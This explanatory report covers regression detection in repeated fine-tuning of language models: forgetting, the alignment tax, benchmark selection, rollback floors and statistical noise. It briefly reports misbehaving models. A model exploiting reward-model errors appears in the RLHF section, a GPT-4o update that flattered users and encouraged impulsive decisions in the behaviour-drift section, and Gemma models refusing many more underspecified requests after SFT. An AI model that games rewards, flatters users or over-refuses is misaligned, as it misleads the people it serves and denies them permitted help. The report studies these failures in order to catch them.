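# Detecting Regressions During Repeated Fine-Tuning: Benchmarks, Diversity Measures and Rollback Thresholds

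## Why a round of fine-tuning can damage what it was not meant to change

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that already works. Developers use it to make a general model follow instructions, solve harder mathematics, write in a certain style or refuse dangerous requests. A commercial chat model goes through many rounds of fine-tuning, and each round starts from an earlier version of the model or uses text that an earlier version produced. The model that a round produces, called the candidate, may be better at what the developers were working on but worse at something they did not mean to change. Such a loss is called a regression. To find regressions, developers compare the candidate with an earlier model, called the reference model. If the loss is too large, they can discard the candidate and return to the earlier model, which is called a rollback.

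### What training changes

A language model is a function from text to probabilities. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

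$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

These probabilities over all possible answers are the model's output distribution. Every training method below changes this distribution by adjusting the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the function.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers that people or other models have written. Training minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the examples, which makes the example answers more probable. A token with probability 0.1 contributes 2.30 to this loss, and 0.69 once its probability has risen to 0.5.

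In preference training, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts the person's choice. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the person picks the higher-scoring answer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model trained only to increase its score may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

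Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the reward model with a program, such as a unit test for code or an exact-match check for a mathematical answer. Verma (2026) describes this as the difference between a learned judge and a program in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook built around failed training runs.

### Why a local change spreads

A language model uses largely the same weights to answer a legal question, write a Korean sentence and find a rhyme. When a developer trains it on legal questions, the update changes those weights to lower the loss on legal questions, and this also shifts the model's other predictions by amounts that nobody chose. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers often study forgetting as this kind of interference within shared parameters.

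Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) that training on a single fact can change a model's answers to unrelated prompts. They prepared 1,320 short texts that placed a keyword in contexts ranging from ordinary to absurd, including one in which people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. They inserted one text at a time into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of otherwise ordinary training, then tested the model on prompts with no logical connection to the text. After training on the vermilion text, the model also gave vermilion as a colour for sand, human skin and polluted water.

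Their measure of spread is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over the unrelated prompts. If "vermilion" had a probability of 0.0001 as the colour of sand before training and 0.02 after, the ratio is 200. Because the probabilities must add up to one, better answers become less probable. Training on a text about a colour strongly affected other colour prompts but affected prompts about countries or jobs much less. The spread was also fairly predictable, since keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand before training tended to spread and more probable ones hardly did. This suggests that a round on surprising data deserves closer checking than a round on familiar data.

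Fine-tuning can also damage the weights for tokens that never appear in the new data. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row of weights, its output embedding, which the model uses to compute a score for that token. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting they observed to the rows of absent tokens. Raising the probability of one token lowers the others, so these rows still receive small gradients. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales small gradients into steps of ordinary size. Han and colleagues changed one constant in Adam, for the output embedding layer only, so that small gradients produced small steps. This removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven configurations that trained stably, on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

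When a model loses earlier capabilities as it trains on new tasks, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Research on it dates back to McCloskey and Cohen (1989), and researchers disagree about how serious it is in current practice. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using SFT and reinforcement learning with dozens of settings for each. At equal performance on the new task, the model lost much of its score on unrelated benchmarks after SFT and almost none after reinforcement learning. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between SFT and DPO. Under matched training conditions, scores fell by an average of 12.66% after SFT and 2.71% after DPO.

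*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports much less alarming results. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 post-trained models with their starting points and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning data differed so little that they did not separate the two. Selection probably explains part of the relatively low forgetting, because they mostly studied models that developers had chosen to release, and the worst candidates are not released. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small model on one narrow task at a time, with no deliberate protection for old skills. The two results are consistent if narrow training does harm by default and a careful pipeline avoids most of it.

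Harmon and colleagues caution that apparent forgetting, where a model answers a question correctly before a round and wrongly after it, may reflect knowledge that is still in the weights but no longer comes out under the same prompt. They saw models specialised for code answer a question about US presidents and then continue into program code, often with further answers embedded in it, which made it hard for the scorer to extract a single answer.

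### The alignment tax

The classic measurements come from InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with SFT and then RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. RLHF in its plain form had also lowered the scores on several public benchmarks, and they described this cost as an "alignment tax". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) turns the phrase into a formula, in which $\Phi$ is the score on a general test suite:

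$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\text{model before alignment}) - \Phi(\text{model after alignment})$$

The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models. "Few-shot" means that the prompt contained some solved examples or additional passages, and "zero-shot" means that it contained none.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension, few-shot (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
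| DROP, reasoning over a passage, few-shot (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation, few-shot (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Plain RLHF lowered the few-shot SQuADv2 score from 69.75 to 51.95, a drop of 17.80 points, or about a quarter of the original score. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage (last column) by combining each RLHF update with an update that raised the probability of ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, using eight such texts for every RLHF episode. The SQuADv2 drop disappeared, the translation drop shrank from 13.35 points to 3.17, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. The added updates roughly doubled the training time. A stronger penalty for moving away from the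 original model did not achieve the same recovery, even at a hundred times the default strength.

On DROP, mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning reduced the loss in score from 7.49 points to 1.93 when the prompt included solved examples, but only from 14.45 to 12.30 when it didn't. Training on demonstrations alone lowered the zero-shot score to 15.79, yet the same SFT model slightly beat GPT-3 when given examples. It seems that the training changed how the model answers more than it damaged its ability to reason over passages.

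Replay, which mixes old data into the new training data, remains a standard remedy. Han and colleagues combined it with their change to the optimiser and removed 79.8% of the forgetting in one Korean-language setting. But no remedy has made it unnecessary to check for regressions. Thede and colleagues tried merging the old and new weights, and also tried restricting the update to a small set of added weights. Both methods reduced forgetting, but they also lost some of the improvement that the round was meant to produce.

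### What repetition adds

Even with text from earlier training mixed in, longer training brought back some of the drop in benchmark scores. Ouyang and colleagues trained their smallest model for twice the usual number of episodes, and its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

Small losses add up over many rounds. Suppose the base model, from which the series started, scores 80 on a benchmark, and every round lowers the score by 0.8 points. A developer who tolerates a loss of one point against the previous round will accept all of the first ten candidates and end up with a score of 72. Comparing each candidate with the base model would have revealed the problem at the second round, when the total loss reached 1.6 points.

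Real sequences are less regular than that, and a later round can undo earlier damage. In experiments by Thede and colleagues, SFT lowered the instruction-following of Llama models by 13.5%, and a subsequent DPO round reduced that drop to 1.7%. Models can also gain and lose correct answers within a single run. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions a final model got wrong had been answered correctly by at least one earlier snapshot from the same run. Some of those correct answers were surely luck, since a run with many snapshots has many chances at each question, but luck alone can't easily explain the upper end of the range.

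Repeated fine-tuning can also change the training data. In many pipelines, the current model generates answers, a filter selects the best, and the next round trains on those. Kinds of answers that the model rarely produces or the filter rarely selects become scarcer each round. The extreme case is model collapse, which *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a progressive loss of the original data's distribution and diversity through training on the output of earlier models.

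Fine-tuning can damage even the skill that developers are training. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) follows a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned competitive programming from its own attempts. The share of problems it solved at the first try rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. The task had not changed, so interference from a new task cannot explain the collapse. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports a milder decline on medical questions, where two established self-training methods improved and then got worse over five rounds. The paper's own method, which collects more of the difficult examples, kept improving throughout, though the gains shrank. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no unified account of why such loops degrade.

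The reference point for measuring drift also tends to change during training. Long reinforcement learning runs often penalise distance from a fixed earlier model. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), that penalty came to dominate the training and slowed progress, so the researchers periodically replaced the fixed model with a recent snapshot. This helped the run continue, but each replacement also resets the measured distance to zero, however far the model has moved from its base.

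*Llama 2* (2023) describes a project that shows several of these effects. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of its chat models, V1 to V5, as new batches of human comparisons arrived. Reward models lose accuracy on answers unlike those they have seen, so Meta kept retraining its reward model too, and scores from different rounds therefore came from different reward models. In the early rounds, the latest chat model generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the next version trained on those. Up to V3, Meta took these answers only from the previous round. The models kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than its predecessors at composing rhyming lines in poems. For later versions, Meta added the best samples from all earlier rounds, and it reports that this dealt with the problem.

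This evidence is thin because Meta gives no figures and noticed the loss through qualitative analysis of outputs rather than a test score. The case is still useful because an overall improvement hid a narrow loss that few developers would have thought to test for.

### Three kinds of regression

Rhyming is a capability, something a model can or cannot do when asked. Thede and colleagues give a sharper example of a capability regression. They trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, and its score on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro rose by 0.4% and its instruction-following score by 0.7%, but its robustness across languages dropped by 16.4%. A developer who checked only the first two scores would have accepted the candidate.

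Fine-tuning can make a model's outputs less diverse even when every answer stays correct. For example, a model that used to solve a problem sometimes by algebra and sometimes with a diagram may now produce the same algebra every time, and its accuracy may even have gone up. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) found that as models went through repeated self-improvement, their benchmark scores rose, but the variety of their outputs and their performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem fell. *DIVE* (2025) reports that the loss of variety accumulates from one round of preference training to the next.

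Behaviour drift is a change in how a model acts or writes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The standard evaluations before deployment had generally looked good, but OpenAI had run none that tracked sycophancy. Drift can also be harder to notice. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that post-training raised the calibration error of one 12-billion-parameter Mistral model from 0.017 to 0.264. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its answers and the share of them that are right. The model went from well calibrated to badly overconfident.

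The kinds of damage overlap. After SFT, the Gemma models that Thede and colleagues tested became much more likely to refuse underspecified requests, and their compliance fell by 54.9%. A benchmark that marks every refusal as a wrong answer would record this as lost capability, and a developer might then look for missing knowledge when the problem is that the model refuses more often.

### The monitoring loop

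In each round, developers who want to catch such losses train a candidate, measure it and the reference model on the same tests, judge the differences, and then accept the candidate, repair it or roll back.

The measurements are of little use unless both models run under identical settings. In the InstructGPT results, for example, comparing the repaired model's few-shot DROP score (33.34) with GPT-3's zero-shot score (27.53) would wrongly show a gain of 5.81 points. Under matching settings, the repaired model scored 1.93 points lower than GPT-3 with examples in the prompt and 12.30 points lower without them. Thede and colleagues therefore fix the settings for generating text, run every model three times with different random seeds, and express each result as a percentage change from the starting model. Harmon and colleagues likewise standardise the answer format and the sampling temperature,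 which controls how random the outputs are.

Judging a candidate requires a rule, or gate, that treats the round's target differently from everything else. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* proposes a gate that seeks the largest gain on the target without letting any protected capability regress. If a candidate fails, the developer may be able to repair it by changing the data and training again, as OpenAI did with old pretraining text and Meta did with samples from earlier rounds. Otherwise the developer rolls back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o three days after completing the release. A rollback is possible only if the developer has kept the earlier weights. Han and colleagues tried to reverse the damage by editing the affected rows after training, but recovered less than 5% of what the model had lost.

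## Choosing the benchmarks that guard existing abilities

Developers can only reject a candidate model for a loss that their tests detect. The retention suite is the fixed set of tests for abilities that a round of fine-tuning should not affect. To choose these tests, developers have to guess in advance which abilities fine-tuning will damage.

### Which abilities to test

The first thing to test is the skill that the round trains, using questions from outside the training data. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models on corrected versions of the models' own mistakes. One comparison used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, to train the Llama model on medical questions it had answered incorrectly. Afterwards it answered 65.5% of them correctly, but its score on MedMCQA, the much larger benchmark they came from,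 fell from 59% to 57%, so it had learned those questions without getting better at medicine.

The suite also needs tests of skills close to the trained one, because fine-tuning often damages those skills. When Liu and colleagues used LoRA to correct the Llama model's mistakes in school mathematics, its score fell from 48% to 29% on harder competition problems and from 73% to 38% on multi-step arithmetic. Three common-sense benchmarks moved by two points or less, so a suite with only those three would have shown almost no damage. The pattern fits the vermilion experiment, in which a text about one colour mostly disturbed answers about other colours.

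Distant skills still need tests, as the loss of robustness across languages after training on legal data showed. For these, developers usually run a battery of public benchmarks. Shenfeld and colleagues used six to measure forgetting:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene |
| WinoGrande | Work out which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence |
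| TruthfulQA | Answer questions that invite common misconceptions |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions that pass unit tests |

This is a reasonable choice for comparing two training methods, which was its purpose, but it leaves large gaps when used to guard a product. All six benchmarks are in English and consist of short, self-contained questions, and none requires tool use. A model trained on mathematics could lose its ability to use tools without any of the six scores showing it.

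Newer benchmarks cover some of this. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes 657 tasks in which a model operates business software and 66 that it must complete in a computer terminal. Such tests are expensive to run, so they are small. With 66 tasks, one extra failure lowers the score by 1.5 points.

Finally, some skills are so important that losing them should rule out a candidate, whatever else it gained. These skills vary by product. A coding assistant has to produce code that runs, and a model that issues refunds has to get the amount right. Tests of conduct, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests, often belong in this group too. Some benchmarks apply a similar rule in their scoring. The business-software test gives a model no credit for a task on which it violates a guardrail, even if it reaches the goal.

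### When the suite is too narrow

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a regression caused by a change to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model, rather than by training. To make Claude Code, its programming assistant, write less, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests did not detect the regression, and Anthropic released the change on April 16.

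While investigating complaints from users, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that an instruction in the prompt caused a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. It has since promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to be more gradual in releasing changes that might reduce intelligence.

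The case also applies to fine-tuning because the problem was the choice of tests. The first set of evaluations did not include the one that showed the drop, so running the same set for longer would not have helped.

A separate bug in the same period appeared only in long sessions that a user had left and resumed, so a benchmark of single questions could not have caught it. Anthropic had meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests.

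### What makes a good regression test

To detect regressions reliably, a benchmark needs to be one on which the reference model scores well above chance. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that guesses scores about 25%. If the reference model scores 27%, the candidate can lose everything it knew about the subject and drop by only two points. Very hard benchmarks are therefore poor at detecting regressions in small models, even if they are useful for comparing the best ones.

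The test questions must also stay out of the training data, because leaked questions raise the score and can hide a real loss. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the new training data contains 20 that the reference model got wrong. The candidate now answers those 20 correctly but gets 16 others wrong that the reference model got right. Its score rises by two percentage points, although the 16 new errors alone would have lowered it by eight.

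A benchmark can leak through related training material as well as through its exact questions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, increasingly reflected how much a model had trained on the code repositories behind the problems, more than its general programming ability. Some of the benchmark's tests also rejected correct solutions.

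Keeping the questions secret prevents direct leaks, but developers can still tune towards the test. A team that uses one suite to choose among dozens of candidate models will gradually favour those that happen to do well on it. Keeping part of the suite hidden and out of day-to-day choices offers some protection, as does replacing questions occasionally.

Replacing questions conflicts with the need to keep the test the same. The prompt, the scorer, the sampling settings and the amount of reasoning a model may do before it answers all affect the score. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Claude Code scored slightly lower at medium reasoning effort than at high. Artificial Analysis held back updates to its index of model intelligence for months to keep the scores comparable. A developer can solve this problem more easily because the reference model is still available and can be run on the new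 version whenever the suite changes.

Results should be available for each sub-skill, because a single score can rise while one of its parts gets worse. Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ReCatcher*, built a regression test for models that write Python. It runs unit tests to see whether the code works, uses an automatic checker to find syntax errors and poor style, and measures speed and memory use. Both models write ten programs for each task, with the same prompt and a low sampling temperature of 0.1. For correctness and code quality, the result is

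$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{average faults, old model} - \text{average faults, new model}}{\text{number of tasks}} \times 100$$

so a negative number means a regression.

Abbassi and colleagues applied it to a version of CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, fine-tuned on exercises in the Kotlin language. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 small algorithmic tasks, the fine-tuned model showed a 12.93% regression in Python syntax errors, or about 21 more faulty programs per run. Kotlin's syntax probably interfered with Python's.

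Yet the share of programs that failed their unit tests fell by 1.95%. A developer who looked only at whether the programs worked would have seen a small gain and accepted the candidate. The extra syntax errors still matter because they show that the round damaged one skill while improving another. A repair could undo the damage and keep the gain.

The choice of benchmark also made a large difference. On BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks call on common software libraries, the same model's regression in syntax errors was only 0.69%. The order was reversed for a second model, DeepSeek-Coder, trained on the same exercises, which regressed by 1.04% on HumanEval+ and 3.44% on BigCodeBench. Neither benchmark was reliably more sensitive, which is a good argument for running both.

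### What a saturated benchmark can still do

Many familiar benchmarks have become too easy for the best models. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score close to the highest result anyone has reached and their scores no longer differ reliably. They measure this with an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the random error expected in that gap:

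$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{error}}\right)^2\right)$$

The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 were private.

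A developer may still be able to measure a drop on a benchmark with a high index. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, and the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best 91%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, here 100, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating their results. This gives an error of 3.8 points and an index of 0.76. With all 10,000 questions in the usual formula, the error is 0.38 points, and a two-point gap is easy to detect. The index is useful for ranking benchmarks, but a developer should calculate the error for the actual test.

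By late 2026, many standard tests no longer separated the strongest models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its index because models had saturated it. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined 1,000-question version and removed saturated questions from its own knowledge test. The firm now lists MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench as legacy evaluations. Testers may drop a benchmark for reasons other than saturation, but the legacy label is still a reason not to rely on these tests to guard a frontier model. The new index leaves more room, since the top score at its launch was 58.

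Saturation also depends on the model being tested. The two 8-billion-parameter models that Liu and colleagues used scored between 75% and 80% on HellaSwag and below 40% on TruthfulQA. Old benchmarks can remain informative for small models long after leading models have saturated them.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, concludes that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter but is less reliable for fine distinctions. Such a benchmark can therefore be used in regression testing to detect the collapse of an easy skill. In one round of fine-tuning by Liu and colleagues, the Qwen model's score on multi-step arithmetic fell from 98% to 77%, so this nearly saturated test was enough to reveal the regression.

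A saturated benchmark is bad at revealing losses on harder work. For example, suppose a mathematics test has 900 easy questions, of which the reference model answers 99% correctly, and 100 hard ones, of which it answers 50% correctly. Its total score is 94.1%. If a round of fine-tuning lowers the score on the hard questions to 30%, the total drops only to 92.1%, even though the model now gets two fifths fewer hard questions right. If the test had no hard questions, the score would not change. The remedy is to keep the easy test as a quick check, add a harder one, and report the two scores separately.

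### Lost ability or changed answer format

When a candidate fails questions that the reference model could answer, it may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but answer in a way that the scorer rejects. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark scores may mix these two kinds of failure.

The easiest check is to rescore both models' saved answers with a more tolerant scorer. Suppose the reference model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and the candidate 130, an apparent loss of 15 points. Of the candidate's rejected answers, 22 are correct but appear in the middle of a sentence instead of on the required last line. If the reference model's score stays at 160 with the tolerant scorer, the loss in the subject being tested, such as mathematics or medicine, is 8 questions, or 4 points. The other 11 points come from formatting errors, which still matter if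 a program has to read the answers but need a different repair.

If re-scoring does not explain the lower score, developers can add a few solved examples to the prompt. These show the model what kind of answer to give but are usually too few to teach it a new skill. In the InstructGPT results on DROP, solved examples removed the SFT model's apparent loss.

Briefly retraining the model is a stronger test. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model learned one task and then trained on a second. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the knowledge was still there, the researchers fine-tuned the model for one pass over half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. If the knowledge had gone, its score there should have stayed near zero. They concluded that most of the knowledge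 had survived.

The amount of data needed to restore an ability is a clue to whether it was hidden or lost. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that 50 to 100 examples and one to three passes through them are often enough to restore a hidden ability, whereas a lost one requires extensive retraining on the full data.

Training a model on half of the items and testing it on the other half works well for isolated facts, since learning where one person was born does not help a model answer where another was. The test is less conclusive for general skills, because training on half of a set of algebra problems can teach a model to solve the other half, whether or not it could solve them before. If a similar model that never had the skill learns much more slowly from the same examples, the candidate probably kept some of the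 skill.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single measurement can mislead. The researchers trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall all the facts. They then trained it only on biographies of new people, whose answers overlapped with those in set B but not set A. During this second stage, recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined without recovering again.

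Their explanation is that the first updates moved the model's internal representations of everyone, old and new, in the same direction, which favoured the new answers and hid the old ones. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shared shift shrank and many old facts became accessible again. But smaller changes to individual facts kept accumulating and caused the lasting loss. When the new answers overlapped with both old sets, the model forgot steadily, without the collapse and recovery.

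Testing this model only during the collapse would have overstated the permanent damage, and testing it only at the recovery would have missed the slow decline that followed. Testing several snapshots from a round avoids both mistakes. Palit and colleagues also built a simplified version of the model. Even at its lowest point, this version still ranked most of the hidden facts first among the possible answers from their own set. Comparing the probabilities of a few plausible answers can therefore reveal knowledge that a free-form question misses.

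Shenfeld and colleagues instead compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. They measured how well paragraphs that lay close together before training stayed close together afterward, on a scale where 1 means no change. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. Because the measure ignores any shift that all paragraphs share, the low score suggests that SFT did more than hide old abilities in the way Palit and colleagues describe, though it does not show which abilities suffered.

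These checks help in choosing a repair. An ability that is hidden but still in the weights may need only a few examples of the old task, while a lost one may require a rollback. Either way, the regression still counts against the candidate, because users get wrong answers.

### Kinds of floor

To turn a score into a decision, developers set a floor, the lowest score at which they will still accept a candidate. They can define it in several ways:

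| Kind of floor | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | The candidate scores at least 70 | Allows a fall from 90 to 70 |
| Loss against a reference model | The candidate loses at most 2 points | Losses add up if the reference changes every round |
| Retention ratio | The candidate keeps at least 97% of the reference score | Misleading when guessing earns points |
| Minimum per sub-skill | Every part of the suite meets its own floor | More tests mean more false alarms from random error |

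The numbers here are illustrative. An absolute floor suits skills for which a product has a fixed requirement, and it stays the same across rounds of fine-tuning. A floor set relative to the reference model protects the level the model has already reached.

The retention ratio is the candidate's score divided by the reference model's:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s_{\text{candidate}}}{s_{\text{reference}}} \times 100\%$$

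The retention ratio, a model's score after fine-tuning divided by its score before, can be used to compare tests with different scales, but it overstates how much models retain on multiple-choice tests. The Llama model that Liu and colleagues used scored 42% on high-school mathematics questions with four options. If it forgot all its mathematics and guessed, it would score about 25% and still have a retention ratio of about 60%. Subtracting the guessing score from both scores first gives the correct ratio of zero.

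Any of the first three floors can fail badly when a developer applies it to an average. Liu and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on the Qwen model, fine-tuning only a small set of weights that they had linked to its mistakes. Its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark they wanted to improve, rose from 80% to 87%. These are its results on eight other tests:

| Test | Before | After | Retention |
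|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 56 | 57 | 102% |
| HellaSwag | 75 | 75 | 100% |
| WinoGrande | 68 | 68 | 100% |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 78 | 78 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 50 | 55 | 110% |
| MMLU, high-school statistics | 72 | 74 | 103% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 98 | 77 | 79% |
| Average | 66.63 | 65.00 | 97.6% |

The average fell by 1.63 points. A developer who allowed a two-point loss in the average, or required 97% retention, would have accepted this candidate. Its arithmetic score had fallen by 21 points, but gains on other tests offset 8 of them, and the remaining 13 were averaged over eight tests. A rule that no single test may lose more than five points would have rejected it.

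Averaging over several rounds or models hides still more. Liu and colleagues report that their full method retained 99.4% of the original performance, averaged over eight tests in each of 20 repair experiments. In one of those experiments, which repaired the Llama model's medical mistakes, the eight-test average fell from 62.38 to 59.75, a retention of 95.8%. A developer deciding whether to release that model would need the 95.8% figure and the eight scores behind it.

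## Telling a real drop from noise

A floor or a margin is only useful if the developer knows how much a score can vary by chance. A candidate that is as good as its reference model will score lower in roughly half of all comparisons. Rejecting every candidate that scores lower would therefore discard many good ones, but a rule loose enough to avoid this may accept candidates that have regressed.

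### Standard error, p-value and power

Suppose a model would answer 80% of all school mathematics questions correctly. On a test of 1,000 of them it might get 788 right, or 811. The standard error is the typical size of this deviation from the true value. For questions marked right or wrong, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ the number of questions. Here it comes to 1.26 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, in this case 2.5 points either way. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

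The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and in many benchmarks they aren't. DROP, one of the tests on which InstructGPT's score fell, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated a standard error of 0.44 points on DROP with the ordinary formula and 1.34 points with a formula that accounts for the grouping. On a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. A developer who uses the smaller figure will mistake ordinary fluctuations for regressions.

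The p-value is the probability of seeing a drop at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when this probability is below 5%. Regression tests are usually one-sided, meaning they test only for drops and not for gains. A high p-value does not show that the candidate is undamaged, because the test may have been too small to detect the damage.

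Power is the probability that a test will detect a real drop of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. With a one-sided 5% threshold, a test reaches 80% power when the real drop is about 2.5 standard errors of the difference between the two scores (1.645 for the threshold plus 0.842 for the power). In an example by Miller, detecting a three-point difference in either direction with 80% power required 969 questions, assuming no randomness in the model's answers.

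### Noise in the questions and in the answers

A score depends on which questions happened to be in the test and on which answers the model happened to generate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise. If $x$ is the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer around that chance, the variance of a score on a randomly chosen question is

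$$\text{Var}(s) = \text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$$

Data noise remains even if a model always gives the same answers. Wang imagines two models that take the same 100 true-or-false questions, where one always gets 50 right and the other 52. Another 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order, since a score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of five points. Rerunning the suite reuses the same questions, so the spread between reruns understates the total noise unless the developer cares only about those exact questions.

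Sampling several answers per question and averaging their scores reduces prediction noise, the random variation in a model's answers to the same question. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Differences between questions then contribute a variance of 1/12, and prediction noise contributes 1/6 when each question is answered once. With $K$ answers per question, the total variance shrinks to $(1 + 2/K)/3$ of its original size. Two answers remove a third of the variance and six remove five ninths. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, because the variance between questions remains.

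Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to reduce this noise, even though it seems to take less compute. On a true-or-false question, it would turn a 51% chance of a right answer into certainty and a 49% chance into zero. In the example above, this raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the original total variance. A temperature of zero may also be a setting that the model's users never encounter.

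### Comparing the models question by question

The candidate and the reference model answer the same questions, and questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Part of the noise therefore affects both scores equally and cancels in the difference. An unpaired comparison, which uses only the two totals, ignores this. A paired comparison looks at the difference on each question. Wang shows how much this helps on the 164 tasks of HumanEval, for typical pairs of models that solve about half of them:

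| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per task | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per task | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

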